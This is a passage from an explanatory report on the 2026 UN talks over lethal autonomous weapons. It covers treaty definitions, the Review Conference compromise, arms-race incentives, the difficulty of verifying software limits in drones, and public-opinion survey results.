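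The effect of the cuts depends on whether the ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit survived. That ban was paragraph 32 in July, and Turkey still listed a paragraph 32 among the existing obligations a few hours before adoption. If the ban survived, a commander would still need a weapon whose effects she can foresee, but she would not have to show how often it fails. Investigators would also lose an agreed basis for demanding that a weapon record why it mistook a tractor for a troop carrier.

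The adopted definition is broad. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before adoption that the test is what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a class, but not one that attacks a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as a particular formation. The area-search drone would therefore count as an autonomous weapon if its autonomous mode stayed installed, even if its commander required the operator to approve every strike.

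### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the text and decide by consensus how to continue. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

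The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Anews reported that the expert group will spend two more years developing an instrument and will recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons states could prohibit and which they could only regulate.

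The group must now produce an instrument, which goes beyond another round of discussion. But the mandate does not settle the point the sides disagree on most, and any member can still block a binding result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In September, Austria had warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues.

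Counts of supporters vary because they measure different commitments. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 CCW members. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 CCW members. Those 70 make up about 55 percent of the CCW's 128 members, which is enough to win a majority vote but not to reach a decision by consensus.

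The UN General Assembly decides by majority. It passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirms that human rights law applies to these weapons alongside IHL. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a new resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for one without accepting any particular limit on its own drones.

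### Competition between armies

The main argument for binding rules is that armies at war, or preparing for it, push one another to loosen their limits. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes an arms race that is speeding up the spread of these weapons. A simple model shows how this can happen even if nobody wants it. Suppose two armies each decide whether their drones may keep searching for targets after losing the link to their operators. The numbers are invented and combine military advantage with harm to each side's own people.

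| | B keeps strict limits | B loosens its limits |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps strict limits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +2 |
| A loosens its limits | A: +2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 points by loosening its limits, and the same is true for B. Both therefore loosen them and end up at −1, although both would have preferred 0. A treaty can change this if breaking it carries a cost:

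chance of detection × cost if detected > gain from breaking the rule

If violating a treaty brings a gain of 2 and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the penalty has to exceed 4 to deter a violation. If the chance is only 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed 20. A treaty that is hard to verify therefore needs very heavy penalties, or governments that would feel bound by it anyway.

The model fits less well when an army has its own reasons to keep a limit. For example, an army would stop its drones from attacking friendly troops even without a treaty. The model also assumes that both sides are worse off when both loosen their limits. Russia claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and if that were true of a particular use, banning it for both sides would leave both worse off.

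National commands also can't control a weapon once someone else has it. The ICRC warns that weapons designed to target people could spread to policing, where the law permits force only as a last resort, or to armed groups and criminals. Armenia regretted that the September draft did not address transfers. Even a government satisfied with its own operating limits has reason to care what limits later buyers apply.

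### Limits fitted to the mission

Opponents of common rules stress how much missions differ. Singapore gave the example of an air-defence system that has only seconds to respond, so a person could not meaningfully intervene while it was operating. It therefore objected to a proposal that humans remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only part of the control an armed force exercises, and that a rule focused on one point in a weapon's life could miss the rest. Russia wants states to choose the forms of control themselves, while Austria fears that "a myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law.

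Technology also changes faster than treaties. The Estonian anti-jamming device that went out of date in three months would have been replaced several times during one two-year mandate. Brazil's ambassador complained at the Review Conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. He was frustrated by the slow talks, but a government that opposes binding rules could use the same fact to argue against writing technical limits into a text that is hard to amend.

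This is a good argument against putting a figure such as 20 minutes into a treaty, but a much weaker one against the drafts of 2025 and 2026, which contain no such figures. The ICRC pointed out during the September session that the measures set no maximum area or time and reflect what armed forces already do with existing weapons. Under a binding duty to limit every mission, the commander would still decide whether the limit should be 20 minutes or two hours.

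That flexibility would let a lax government comply by writing down very loose limits. Common numerical limits for a few well-understood uses would help, such as a maximum search time over inhabited land, with a procedure for revising them. States would have to agree on those uses before setting any numbers, and the dispute over the number of engagements suggests that even this would be difficult.

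A binding treaty might also attract only the states that least need restricting. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines accepted that risk in 1997, when they concluded their treaty outside the CCW and without the United States, Russia or China. If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons did the same, no state could veto the text, but the armies that use such weapons most could ignore it.

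### Checking limits that are in the software

Inspectors can count missiles and tanks, but they can't see most operating limits by looking at a drone. These limits are lines in a program or values that someone enters before launch, so two drones that look identical can have different limits. If an inspector without access to the area-search drone's code finds that its battery lasts 40 minutes at 25 metres per second, the inspector can calculate that it can fly 60 kilometres at that speed, but not whether its software restricts it to a shorter distance.

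| Limit | What the hardware shows | What depends on software or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engagements | It carries two missiles | Whether it must ask before the second |
| Duration | It can fly for 40 minutes | Whether it stops after 20 |
| Area | It can fly 60 kilometres one way | Whether it stays in a rectangle of 4 by 3 kilometres |
| Type of target | It has a camera and a powerful computer | Which objects it attacks |

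A circle with a radius of 60 kilometres covers about 11,300 square kilometres, more than 900 times the area the commander marked. The hardware therefore gives some assurance about the number of engagements, very little about the area, and none about which targets the drone will attack. Limits built into the hardware, such as a smaller battery, would be easier to check, but they would also restrict the drone on missions where nobody objects to a longer flight.

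Defining autonomous weapons by capability creates a related difficulty. If inspectors count everything a software update could enable, they will have to treat a vast number of drones as autonomous weapons. But if they count only software installed at the time of the inspection, an army can delete the autonomous mode beforehand and restore it afterwards.

Reading the code would reveal more, but it would also reveal the target profile, which an enemy could use to disguise a tank. Governments and manufacturers guard such information closely. In September, Turkey stated for the record that the report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy. It required each state to investigate possible violations through its own internal mechanisms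 and did not provide for an outside inspector.

Inspectors could get around some of the secrecy by staging scenes and watching what the finished drone does. But software can detect a test and behave differently, as it did in Volkswagen's diesel cars during emissions tests before US regulators exposed the company in 2015. An army could also load different settings after the inspectors had left.

The engagement records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed may be a more practical route. Cryptography could protect them from later editing:

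1. After a mission, the army stores a log of the orders, settings, sensor images and strikes.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log, and sends only the hash to a treaty organisation.
3. If someone alleges an unlawful attack, the organisation asks for the log of that mission.
4. It computes the hash again. If the codes match, nobody has changed the log since the army sent the first one.

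The army keeps its secrets unless there is a complaint, and then reveals one mission. The method can't prove that the log was accurate when it was written, or that the army logged every mission. A one-way drone that explodes while out of contact leaves no record of its last minutes. The army could still store the orders and settings before launch, which would show whether the commander had set a time limit and an area.

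Without such records, outsiders depend on wreckage, videos and the claims of the two sides. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in particular attacks. Wreckage can reveal more, as the unencrypted code in the Russian drone did, but an army could easily encrypt its settings to hide them.

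A treaty is less valuable when compliance is hard to verify, but it still has some value. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system either, and many rules of IHL rely on training, military courts and the fear of exposure. National discretion is no easier to check. When a government promises to control its own weapons, outsiders must trust the same hidden settings, and they have no agreed standard for judging what comes to light.

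### Public opinion in nine countries

Governments on both sides of the dispute need some support at home. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed an online survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos conducted in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

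| Role of AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Acts with a human in the loop | Recommends evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts autonomously | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

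Support was consistently higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in all nine countries. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of that system, but this belief had little bearing on their view of military AI in general. The best predictor of overall support was a belief in AI's benefits to society, followed by a hawkish view of military force.

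Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive, but found they were more supportive. They suggest some respondents may see military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary. If so, warnings about the technology could increase support for keeping up with rivals as easily as support for a treaty.

The survey left out Russia, Israel and Ukraine, where public opinion may differ most because of the wars. It also described the autonomous system as a defence system that destroys "enemy units", with no mention of civilians, a time limit, an area or a fallback. Support might have been higher for a ship's gun that fires only at missiles and lower for a drone searching farmland. The ranking shows discomfort with removing people from lethal attacks, but none of the six questions was about who should set the conditions for doing so.
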